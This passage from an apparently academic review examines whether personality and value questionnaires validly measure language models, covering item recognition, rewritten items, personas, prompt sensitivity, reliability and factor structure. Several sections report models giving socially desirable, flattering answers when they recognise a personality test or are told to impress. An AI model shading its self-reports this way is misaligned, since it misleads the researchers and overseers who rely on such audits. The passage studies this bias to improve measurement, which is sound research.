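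Models may also know the questionnaires from their training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four inventories, including the BFI and the PVQ. When the models had to choose which construct an item measured from the full list, their mean F1 was 0.94. When they were told to aim for a particular score on an item, their answers were off by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5's were off by 0.10. Random answers on a five-point scale would be off by 1.73.

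Few of the models could recite the items. When asked for an item by its number, the average model produced text about as close to the original as a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 came closer, and correctly filled in a missing key word in 79 per cent of items, compared with an average of 39 per cent. Most models therefore seem to recognise a construct from the wording without remembering the exact item, so they could probably tell what a new questionnaire in the same style measures just as easily.

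People, too, can see what "is talkative" measures. This is not in itself a defect, because a talkative person who understands the question can answer it truthfully. Psychologists trust such items because of outside evidence, such as the peer descriptions that Soto and John collected for the BFI-2. The recognition tests show that models could answer consistently without having a disposition, but they don't show that this is what models do. Choi and colleagues also did not give people the recognition test. People might do badly on the everyday replies too, because the tags on those replies come from correlations, not from anyone reading the text.

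### Rewriting the items

Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test by rewriting all 84 items of the two long questionnaires to hide the cues, while keeping the intended construct, the answer scale and the keying. "Is outgoing, sociable" became "leaves a party with three new phone numbers", and "worries a lot" became an item about lying awake and going over the next day's appointments.

| | BFI, original | BFI, rewritten | PVQ, original | PVQ, rewritten |
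|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by models (F1) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Eta-squared | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.526 | 0.432 |
| Agreement with reply probabilities | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

On the BFI, eta-squared fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). The grouping by construct, measured from the level expected by chance, shrank by about three fifths. In three models it was no longer distinguishable from chance, and a fourth had no significant grouping on either version. On the PVQ, the grouping shrank by about a third. It fell in only five of the eight models, and the average change was not significant (p = 0.078). The rewriting also disguised the PVQ items less, since the models still recognised most of the values.

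However, the rewritten items may measure something else. Each one describes a single situation, while a broad description like "outgoing" summarises many. A sociable person may never collect phone numbers at parties, so answers to such specific items would probably group less tightly in people too. Many of the new items also depend on having a body and a household, such as those about a clenched jaw, unwashed laundry or a heart that races when the phone rings. A model might reject these because they cannot apply to it, whatever they are meant to measure. On the PVQ, one of the power items now describes someone who names a restaurant when the group can't decide, but that person could equally be doing the group a favour.

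Profiles from the original and rewritten versions still correlated at 0.72 for values and 0.65 for traits, and the rewritten versions agreed better with the reply probabilities. Both results suggest that the rewriting did not simply make the items worse. But Choi and colleagues did not give the rewritten items to people. If people's answers kept their structure while the models' answers lost it, there would be much stronger evidence that the structure in the models' answers depended on wording that reveals what the items measure.

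### Instruction tuning and personas

If models answer consistently because they recognize what an item measures, training them to answer as an assistant should might make them more consistent. The study compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On the original PVQ items, tuning raised eta-squared in all four pairs, from 0.417 to 0.613 on average. On the rewritten items, the average barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.447. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in every pair, but with only four pairs the p-value cannot be lower than 0.0625. The BFI results showed no consistent pattern.

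Tuning also raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. The matching scores from reply probabilities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Tuning changed the reply probabilities in much the same way across model pairs, but the values that gained were not the ones that gained on the PVQ.

Personas produced a similar split. The researchers told seven models that they were, for example, male, over 80 or right-wing, and measured how each persona shifted the ten values. They used cosine similarity to compare these shifts with the differences between the same groups among 37,398 European Social Survey respondents. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of shifts point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

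| Persona | PVQ, 40 items | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the PVQ, most personas moved the models' answers in the direction of the real group's, but too far. Relative to the spread of the value profile, the shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences. The probabilities of the model's replies to everyday queries give no evidence that it can play an 80-year-old convincingly, though a researcher who saw only the PVQ would conclude that it can, with some exaggeration.

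The shifts in reply probabilities that Choi and colleagues call incoherent have a pattern. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so men's differences from the average are the opposite of women's. A similarity of −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one therefore means that both prompts moved the replies towards women's values. Similarly, both political personas moved the replies towards the left. The models may have reacted more to the presence of a persona instruction than to its content. A comparison with a neutral instruction of similar length would test this.

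### Social desirability

A language model that recognises a construct can usually also tell which answer looks good. The trait-and-bias model implies that balanced keying leaves a preference for such answers in the score. Suppose respondents are equally extraverted and differ only in how strongly they favour the desirable answer. If this preference has a variance of 0.5 and each item has a noise variance of 0.5, alpha on a balanced ten-item scale is 10 × 0.5 / (10 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.91. The forward and reverse means also move in opposite directions, as they would for a real trait.

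Comparing trait scores can reveal a model's preference for socially desirable answers, because that preference raises extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness together and lowers neuroticism. Changing how the questionnaire is given can also reveal it. In 2023, Salecha and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time, varying how many of 100 Big Five items they put into one prompt. As the number increased from 1 to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Averaged over the five traits, the change was 1.20 human standard deviations.

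Models can more easily tell that questions come from a personality test when they see more of them at once. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. A longer prompt also gives a model more text to stay consistent with, which could have caused some of the shift. But when GPT-4 was given a single item, telling it that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking five items at once. The shift was about as large when the items were paraphrased, so it did not depend on remembering their exact words.

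Alpha did not indicate a problem. It was above 0.80 for each trait and above 0.93 for all the items together, although they cover five supposedly distinct traits. With 100 items, a mean correlation of 0.12 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.93, and a shared preference for desirable answers could cause a correlation of that size.

More recent models still describe themselves favourably. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) gave GPT-5 the BFI 20 times. The model averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human 3.18, so its answers were not flattering on every trait. High scores alone do not prove distortion, because an assistant trained to be careful may in fact be careful. Salecha and colleagues provide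 better evidence of distortion, since a lasting disposition should not depend on how many questions are asked at once.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how far models can shift their scores when told to. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once told to be honest and once told to make a very good impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were significant.

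The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in pairs, and the model indicated which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. The two statements described different traits but were almost equally desirable, so recognising the traits no longer helped a respondent to look good. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

The experiment shows how favorably models can present themselves when asked to, but it doesn't measure how much they do so by default, and the "honest" answers may already contain some of the same bias. Scores from matched pairs also followed the assigned personality profiles less closely than ratings did, although most of the correlations stayed above 0.50. Part of that drop may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues therefore suggest ordinary ratings for checking how well a model follows a persona under honest conditions,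 and matched pairs for audits where there is an incentive to score well.

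## Stability under repetition, reordering and rephrasing

Researchers calculate Cronbach's alpha from a single set of answers, so it cannot show whether a model would give the same answers again. Papers on language models often use "reliable" for several kinds of consistency at once. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), for example, treats consistency over time, across question orders and across arrangements of the answer options as one property. A model can have some of these without the others, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

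| Does the model give the same answer... | Nearest classical form of reliability |
|---|---|
| when it gets the same prompt again? | Test-retest |
| when the items or answer options are in a different order? | Parallel forms, with the same items in a new layout |
| when the item is reworded or negated? | Parallel forms for rewording; for negation, internal consistency between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items |
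| later in a conversation? | Test-retest, with other experiences in between |

A model that starts with an empty context has no access to its earlier answers, so repeating a questionnaire mainly measures how random the model's output is, unless the company has updated the model between runs.

A high alpha is compatible with instability of all four kinds. Suppose each respondent has a lasting level on the trait, with variance L across respondents. On each occasion, something also shifts all of a respondent's recoded answers together, with variance T, and each answer has independent noise with variance N. For a scale of k items,

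alpha = k(L + T) / [k(L + T) + N]

correlation between two occasions = kL / [k(L + T) + N]

If the variance is 0.1 for lasting differences (L), 0.9 for temporary shifts shared by all items (T) and 1 for noise in each item (N), a ten-item scale has an alpha of 0.91 but a correlation of only 0.09 between occasions. Alpha is high because a temporary shift affects every item, which makes the answers consistent within an occasion. A new layout, a new wording or an earlier conversation could cause such a shift. Repeating the questionnaire unchanged can cause one only if the items share a context, so that a chance first answer influences the rest.

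### The early robustness studies

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested whether a model's most probable answer to an item stayed the same when the prompt changed. They turned 39 questionnaires into 693 statements that a model had to accept or reject. Some of the prompt changes were trivial, such as adding a space after the final colon, which cut the share of valid answers from Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 100 per cent to zero. When the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, 88 per cent of GPT-4's answers stayed the same.

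They also tested 15 models on changes to the content. When the two answer options swapped places, most models kept more than 70 per cent of their answers. Negating the statement should reverse the answer, but ten models reversed it only about half the time or less. Three models, Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached 60 per cent on all the content tests.

Reordering is an easier test than negation because a model can pass it while ignoring the statement. If a model answers "yes" at random 90 per cent of the time, it will give the same answer twice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases, but opposite answers to a statement and its negation in only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. Shu and colleagues point out that always answering "yes" inflates the reordering score. They also found that adding a persona, even "You are a normal person", lowered consistency under negation on average, although personas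 can raise Cronbach's alpha.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models the 300-item IPIP inventory. They used three prompts from earlier studies, each with the answer scale in its original and reversed order. The differences between score distributions were statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for each Llama model.

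| Prompt | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Extraversion, scale reversed | Neuroticism, scale reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Rating from 1 to 5, no list of options | 2.47 | 2.52 | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The two traits rise and fall together, which suggests that the prompts changed ChatGPT's preferred rating, not its apparent personality. The scores probably also include reverse-keyed items that nobody recoded. With one of the reversed prompts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. If the scores were recoded, the model must have answered 4 to every forward-keyed item and 2 to every reverse-keyed one. It more likely answered 4 throughout. The experiment is therefore good evidence that layout affects how models use a rating scale, but weaker evidence about how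 it affects properly scored traits.

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) reports that some models changed their answers when the options were in reverse order. Others chose one option for most items, whatever the statement, prompt or order, so they would pass any test of repetition or reordering.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, judged the 44-item BFI reliable when given to language models. They tested four models with every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, which made 2,500 configurations per model. They also shuffled the items and presented 17 to 27 of them at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the configurations, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among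 people. About 3 per cent of the results were outliers, nearly all from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that had numbered options in descending order. The model's scores also did not change significantly in fortnightly tests from September 2023 to January 2024, although OpenAI updated it during that time.

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether 21 models expressed the same values after conversations on different topics. Each model exchanged three messages with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, and then answered the 40-item PVQ. The researchers calculated two correlations between topics:

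- **Rank-order stability** compares the order of personas on one value. It is high if Gandalf scores above the same characters on benevolence after every topic.
- **Ipsative stability** compares the order of the ten values within one respondent. It is high if the model always ranks benevolence above power, for example.

Without a persona, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84, which measures how well a model keeps its values in the same order across topics. When it played 60 characters from Tolkien's books, its rank-order stability, which measures how well the differences between characters persist across topics, was only 0.43. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the rank-order figures were 0.20 and 0.15. A model that gave every character the same values in the same order would have perfect ipsative stability but no stable differences between characters.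 The models ran with default sampling settings, so part of the instability may be random. Testing them repeatedly on the same topic would show how much.

### Why the verdicts differ

Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Gupta and colleagues, even though both teams tested OpenAI chat models and Huang's team included all three of Gupta's prompt templates. Gupta's team presented one item at a time and tested whether pairs of prompts gave different results, while Huang's team presented many items together and measured the spread of results over thousands of configurations. A few prompts can give sharply different results even if most give similar ones.

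Huang and colleagues' comparison with people is not quite the right one. The human figures measure how much people differ from one another, while the model's figures measure how much one respondent's score changes between versions of a test. The corresponding human figure is the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

On a test with a reliability of 0.80, human standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 imply a standard error of measurement of about 0.31 to 0.40 for one person's score. GPT-3.5's scores therefore varied about as much as one person's would on a reasonably good test. This supports the favourable verdict, but less strongly than the original comparison suggests.

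The same variation may still be too large for comparing models. If the standard deviation of average scores across models is 0.3, and the standard deviation of each model's score across configurations is also 0.3, the reliability of the comparison is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.50.

Trait scores can be stable even when single answers are not, because they average over several items. If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.8 across prompts, and changes in different items are unrelated, the mean of the eight items in the BFI extraversion scale has a standard deviation of 0.8/√8 = 0.28. For the mean of 60 items, it is 0.10. The same model would therefore look much less stable in a study of single answers than in a study of trait scores.

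Averaging doesn't help if a prompt shifts all the recoded answers in the same direction. If half the variance of each answer comes from such a shift, the mean of 60 items still has a standard deviation of 0.57.

How stable a test appears also depends on the statistic used. Suppose three models score 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 with one layout and 3.7, 3.9 and 4.1 with another. The correlation between layouts is 1, yet every score has moved by half a point. Researchers can use these scores to rank the models, but not to determine whether a particular model is above the human average.

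### Studies from 2026

Rewording is still a problem for newer models. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) cites *Persistent instability in LLM's personality measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that rewording items changes answers substantially. It also uses that paper's paraphrases in a larger design, where "is talkative" becomes, for example, "has a lot to say" or "is often chatting".

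The design combines five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the item and the option symbols, which makes 3,125 prompts per item. The researchers tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the five answers, then compared prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt always gives a 3 and another always gives a 4, the distance is 1. On the BFI, the average distance between prompts meant to be equivalent ranged from 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model.

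Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the explained variation came from prompt artefacts, meaning changes that should not affect the answer:

artefact share = variation explained by the four artefacts / variation explained by the artefacts and the persona

If the persona explains 20 per cent of the variation in an item and the artefacts explain 12, 10, 5 and 3 per cent, the artefact share is 30 of the 50 percentage points explained, or 60 per cent. The share exceeded 50 per cent for many items, and for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter models. In most models, changing the instructions and option symbols had larger effects than paraphrasing the item or persona.

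The artefact share depends on the personas as well as the model. One persona is a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which implies little about most BFI items. If the five personas should score about the same on an item, even an ideal model would show little persona variation. The share also rises with every artefact a researcher adds to the design. The analysis covers single items, so it does not show how much of the instability would remain in a trait score.

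In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result with sharply different personas. They told seven larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to act as people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The models completed a 12-item self-report, scored from 0 to 36, in 50 separate conversations per condition. The average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 respectively. The persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in scores and the wording of the prompt for 0.5 per cent. However, the three prompts differed only in how they described the persona, and this had one of the weaker effects in Schwager and colleagues' study.

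The 0.5 per cent figure also understates a large effect on one persona. Models with the moderate persona averaged 21.1 when the prompt described the persona in words and 15.1 when it used numerical ratings. For the high persona, the numerical version gave slightly higher scores (30.1 compared with 28.2). The statistical model estimates only an overall effect for each prompt, so differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

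In a second experiment, the same models held neutral conversations of 18 turns. Their average self-reports changed by no more than 0.2 points between turn 6 and turn 18. Over the same period, other language models' ratings of the symptoms shown in their text fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. A model's questionnaire answers can therefore keep matching its assigned persona even as the persona fades from the rest of the conversation.

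Shao and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that models without personas have stable profiles. They gave each of the nine models the full battery five times in each language and trained classifiers to recognise a model from its answers. On a run left out of training, the classifiers identified the correct model about 81 to 83 per cent of the time using answers alone, and about 84 per cent when they also used the pattern of missing answers. Random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on English answers were right up to 78 per cent of the time on Chinese answers, and those trained on Chinese answers were right up to 73 per cent of the time on English ones.

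These results show that the answers contain lasting information about which model produced them. That information isn't necessarily about personality, since a steady preference for the number 4 would also help identify a model. The study covers only some of the four kinds of stability, because the researchers always kept the items in the same order and sent each one as a separate request with no conversation before it. They also tried a second prompt, which changed some models' answers much more than others'. But they ran it two months after the first, and the companies may have updated the models in between.

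*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that trait scores barely changed over five neutral trials but shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. The largest shifts included a drop in conscientiousness in AutoGen, a framework for building agents from language models.

### The ceiling that reliability sets on validity

The limit that poor reliability places on a score's correlations also depends on how reliably the outcome is measured. In classical test theory,

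observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If a score has a retest correlation of 0.55, its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed √0.55, or about 0.74. If the outcome has a reliability of 0.60, the limit falls to √(0.55 × 0.60), or about 0.57. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the outcome is perfectly measured, the expected observed correlation is about 0.22.

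A score has several reliabilities, and the researcher has to choose the one that fits the claim. Suppose models' scores correlate at 0.95 when the same prompt is repeated but at 0.55 when the items are reworded. If the claim is about a tendency that does not depend on wording, the upper limit on validity is about 0.74, the square root of 0.55. This holds even if the researcher never changes the prompt, because the wording still affects each model's score in a way that is unrelated to the tendency, although the effect is constant. Likewise, Mixtral's rank-order stability of 0.43 across conversation topics implies a limit of about 0.66.

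The formula assumes that the errors in the score are unrelated to the outcome. A conversation that changes both a model's answers and its later behaviour could produce a correlation above the formula's limit, and that correlation would come from the conversation rather than a lasting trait.

A stable response bias can make a score perfectly reliable. Suppose ten models each give one rating to every item, and the rating differs between models. If all the items are scored in the same direction, the models' scores will correlate perfectly from one run to the next, but they may not predict anything about how the models behave.

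*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gives an example of stable scores that are wrong. Models played patients whose actual scores on a standard eating-disorder questionnaire had been published. For five of the six models, scores varied between conversations by only about 2 to 4 per cent of their average, and 30 per cent of the items in each condition got the same answer in all 50 runs. But the simulated patients' scores were higher than the published ones. Repeating the questionnaire could not have revealed this error, because the models made it consistently.

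### Treating sensitivity as a property of the model

Some researchers reply that sensitivity to context is worth measuring and should not count as error. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, point out that people also describe themselves differently in a job application than in an anonymous survey. They recommend giving a model many personas and phrasings and reporting the full distribution of scores, especially the extremes. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) finds that models' scores were less stable than people's and proposes that a model's personality is a distribution. Kovač and colleagues compare models by the stability of their values, as one might compare them by knowledge or size.

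This is a reasonable answer to studies that report only a mean. Two models can both average 3 on a scale of authoritarianism when one scores 3 in every context and the other scores 1 with half the personas and 5 with the rest. That difference may matter more than the average to a company that lets customers write their own system prompts.

However, a distribution of scores depends on which contexts the researcher includes, and the range is especially sensitive to this choice. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 1.2 points with ten prompts and 2.0 points with 100, even though the model is the same. The distribution would have a clear meaning if the prompts were a sample of the system prompts that customers actually use, rather than a list the researcher happened to think of.

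The cause of the variation in scores also matters. A model should answer differently when told to play a libertarian instead of a socialist, but not when a colon in the prompt becomes a question mark. If both kinds of variation are combined in one distribution, a model that follows personas well looks the same as one that is easily disturbed by formatting. Kovač and colleagues separate the two by testing whether values change with the persona but stay the same across unrelated topics.

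Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also argue that the average over many phrasings reveals an underlying tendency. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrasing, which is why Schwager and colleagues suggest it too. But if a preference for agreeing or for looking good persists across all the phrasings, it will remain in the average.

### Psychological portraits of 22 models

Researchers sometimes draw strong conclusions from stable profiles. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 Russian-language questionnaires on personality, aggression, attachment and symptoms of mental disorders. They concluded that language models develop "stable personality patterns rather than random sets of traits", and described almost all the models as high in neuroticism and most as melancholic or choleric.

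The researchers tested whether the profiles stayed stable under repetition, but not under a new item order, a reversed scale or different wording. Each model completed each questionnaire three times at each of up to four temperature settings, two of which (0 and 0.1) leave very little randomness. Every run used the same prompt, chosen because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. The prompt contained the whole questionnaire, so earlier answers could influence later ones.

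Fedorinina and colleagues measured stability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. This makes low-scoring scales look unstable. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 3 is 5 per cent of a mean of 60 but 50 per cent of a mean of 6. The highest value for DeepSeek-R1 was 223.6 per cent (100 × √5), which is what five runs give when four score zero and the fifth scores anything above zero. They found that depression and anxiety scales were less stable than personality scales and note that the same is true of people. But if models usually deny symptoms, their low means on these scales could produce this pattern without any resemblance to people.

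Stability also cannot settle disagreements with other studies. *PTCBENCH* reports consistently low neuroticism, and Shao and colleagues found relatively high emotional stability, its opposite, in most of their models. Scores were fairly repeatable in all three studies, but the studies used different models, languages, questionnaires and prompts, any of which could explain the conflict. At most, the portraits support a claim such as "this model, given this Russian prompt, usually returns these scores". Researchers could use that to check whether an updated version answers the same prompt differently, but it does not justify calling a model neurotic.

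Fedorinina and colleagues accept much of this in their limitations section. They write that the validity of the scores is uncertain and that stable answers need not indicate stable internal states. They also say they use words like "depression" metaphorically, though readers who see only the title may not realise this.

The study also tested whether models come to resemble the people who use them. Fifteen volunteers completed the questionnaires and then had their usual chatbot do the same. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at 0.44 to 0.88, which the paper presents as a sign of partial adaptation to users. But some scales have higher typical scores than others, so almost any two sets of scores will correlate to some extent. If participants' scores correlated just as strongly with those of other participants' chatbots, these correlations would not be evidence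 of adaptation.

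## Whether the human factor structure holds in model answers

A score can be stable even when the answers averaged into it are only weakly related. When people answer a Big Five inventory, the items fall into five groups, one for each trait. If the inventory measures the same traits in language models, the items should fall into the same groups when models answer it. Researchers check this with factor analysis, and several have reported that the groups do not appear.

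### The factor model and its fit

For a scale that measures one trait, the factor model is

answer to item i = intercept of i + (loading of i × trait) + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, and researchers usually set zero at the group's average. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. In a five-trait inventory, every item has five loadings. An item about being outgoing should load highly on extraversion and close to zero on the other four traits, a pattern called simple structure.

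Nobody can observe the traits directly, but the factor model implies certain correlations between items. If the items are standardized and their errors are unrelated, two items for the same trait should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. If the two items belong to different traits that correlate at 0.2, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11.

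Exploratory factor analysis starts from the observed correlations and estimates every loading, without being told which items belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states the grouping in advance and fixes the other loadings at zero. Software then finds the remaining values that best reproduce the observed correlations and calculates a statistic, χ², that grows with the mismatch. Two common indices convert it to a standard scale:

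RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated values. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which all items are unrelated. By the usual cut-offs, a good fit has a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

Suppose 100 respondents answer 12 items for one trait. A one-factor model has 24 values to estimate from 78 variances and covariances, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. The baseline model has 66. If χ² is 150 for the one-factor model and 500 for the baseline, RMSEA is √[96 / (54 × 99)] = 0.13 and CFI is 1 − 96/434 = 0.78. Both miss their cut-offs by a wide margin.

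Items with low loadings can make a wrong factor model appear to fit better. Suppose a scale mixes two traits that correlate at 0.5, and a researcher fits a single factor. With loadings of 0.8, items correlate at 0.64 within a trait and 0.32 across traits, and a single factor cannot reproduce that gap. With loadings of 0.4, the correlations are 0.16 and 0.08. The single-factor model is just as wrong, but the gap it fails to reproduce has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.08, so the measured misfit is much smaller. This affects RMSEA more than CFI, because CFI compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model that assumes uncorrelated items, and the baseline's misfit also shrinks when correlations are low.

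### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire is measurement invariant between two groups if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test this in steps, each adding a requirement to the ones before it:

| Also equal in both groups | Usual name | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping of items | Configural | Whether the same dimensions appear |
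| Loadings | Metric | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Intercepts | Scalar | Average trait levels |
| Residual (error) variances | Strict | The spread and precision of scores as well |

Claiming that GPT-4 is more agreeable than the average person requires the questionnaire items to have equal intercepts for GPT-4 and people, because the claim compares averages. If a language model rates every forward-keyed item half a point higher than a person with the same trait level would, its score on a scale made up only of such items is half a point too high. A factor analysis of the model's answers alone cannot reveal this, because a constant shift does not affect correlations.

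### The BFI-2 under 100 personas

Sühr and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a study first posted in 2023 and published in 2025. The first compared the models' answers to the 50-item Big Five Markers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online, counting each model as one respondent. The researchers recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their mean from the mean of the forward-keyed items. They called the difference agree bias. It should be near zero for someone who answers based on what the items say, and it is 4 for someone who always answers 5.

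People's agree bias averaged close to zero, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored about 1.5. Agree bias is twice the bias b in the trait-and-bias model, so the models' scores correspond to shifts of 0.3 to about 0.75 points per answer. GPT-4's score was higher than that of 89 per cent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

The second experiment used the 60-item BFI-2 and 100 personas. The table gives results for the setup in which each persona could see its earlier answers. Alpha and the first three fit columns are averages over the five traits.

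| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait: CFI | One factor per trait: RMSEA | Three sub-factors per trait: CFI | All five traits together: CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst single-factor fit. When the researchers removed the personas and filled in only the first answer themselves, Llama 2's alpha rose to 0.96 and its single-factor CFI fell to 0.39.

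GPT-4's answers fit a factor model with one factor per trait about as well as people's do, though neither reaches the cut-off. When each trait is divided into its three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, the comparative fit index (CFI) rises to 0.90 for people and falls to 0.55 for GPT-4.

That divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sühr and colleagues required the three sub-factors to be uncorrelated. This assumes, for example, that sociable respondents are no more likely than others to be assertive. If the sub-factors could correlate, the single-factor model would be the special case of the three-factor model in which all the correlations equal 1, so adding sub-factors could hardly make the fit worse. The drop to 0.55 therefore comes from the restriction. It suggests that GPT-4's answers about the three facets are closely related,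 not that the facets are missing. The human figure comes from Soto and John's analysis, which probably did not impose the restriction, since facets of one trait are related in humans too.

The pattern of loadings is better evidence. When the researchers extracted five components from all 60 items, human answers formed five clean blocks, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. No language model produced the five blocks in any setup, and only GPT-4 partly separated the two kinds of item. The five-factor fit in the last column is consistent with this, although the human figure comes from the 50-item Big Five Markers rather than the BFI-2. A hundred personas is also a small sample for 60 items, and small samples make fit look worse than it is.

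Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these language models, although they could not run the formal test, which requires the factor model to fit acceptably in each group first. They also argue that alpha and omega cannot be interpreted when the factor model fits poorly. If that rule is applied strictly, the human alpha of 0.87 cannot be interpreted either, since the single-factor CFI for people is only 0.79.

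### Dark traits and average scores

Peereboom and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly instead of assigning it personas. After exclusions, they had answers from 365 people in a sample representative of the United Kingdom, along with 399 sets of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the people and the models the HEXACO-60 and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement, sadistic cruelty and rage.

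The six-factor model of the HEXACO-60 fitted the human answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software estimated correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible. It found no solution for GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse.

An exploratory analysis found seven factors in the human answers, most of them close to the intended traits. It found five factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4, but these mostly mixed items from unrelated traits. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Response bias would produce such a factor, because it moves all the reverse-keyed items together regardless of content. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, with 401 new responses from each model at each temperature, and again found no sensible structure.

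They then worked out what they would have concluded if they had used only average scores, as studies in this field usually do. The table shows some of those scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Respondents | Honesty-humility (1 to 5) | Agreeableness (1 to 5) | Sadistic cruelty (1 to 6) | Correlation of honesty-humility with sadistic cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.58 (0.65) | 3.24 (0.61) | 1.15 (0.36) | −0.33 |
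| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.60 (0.35) | 3.61 (0.27) | 1.68 (1.66) | 0.40 |
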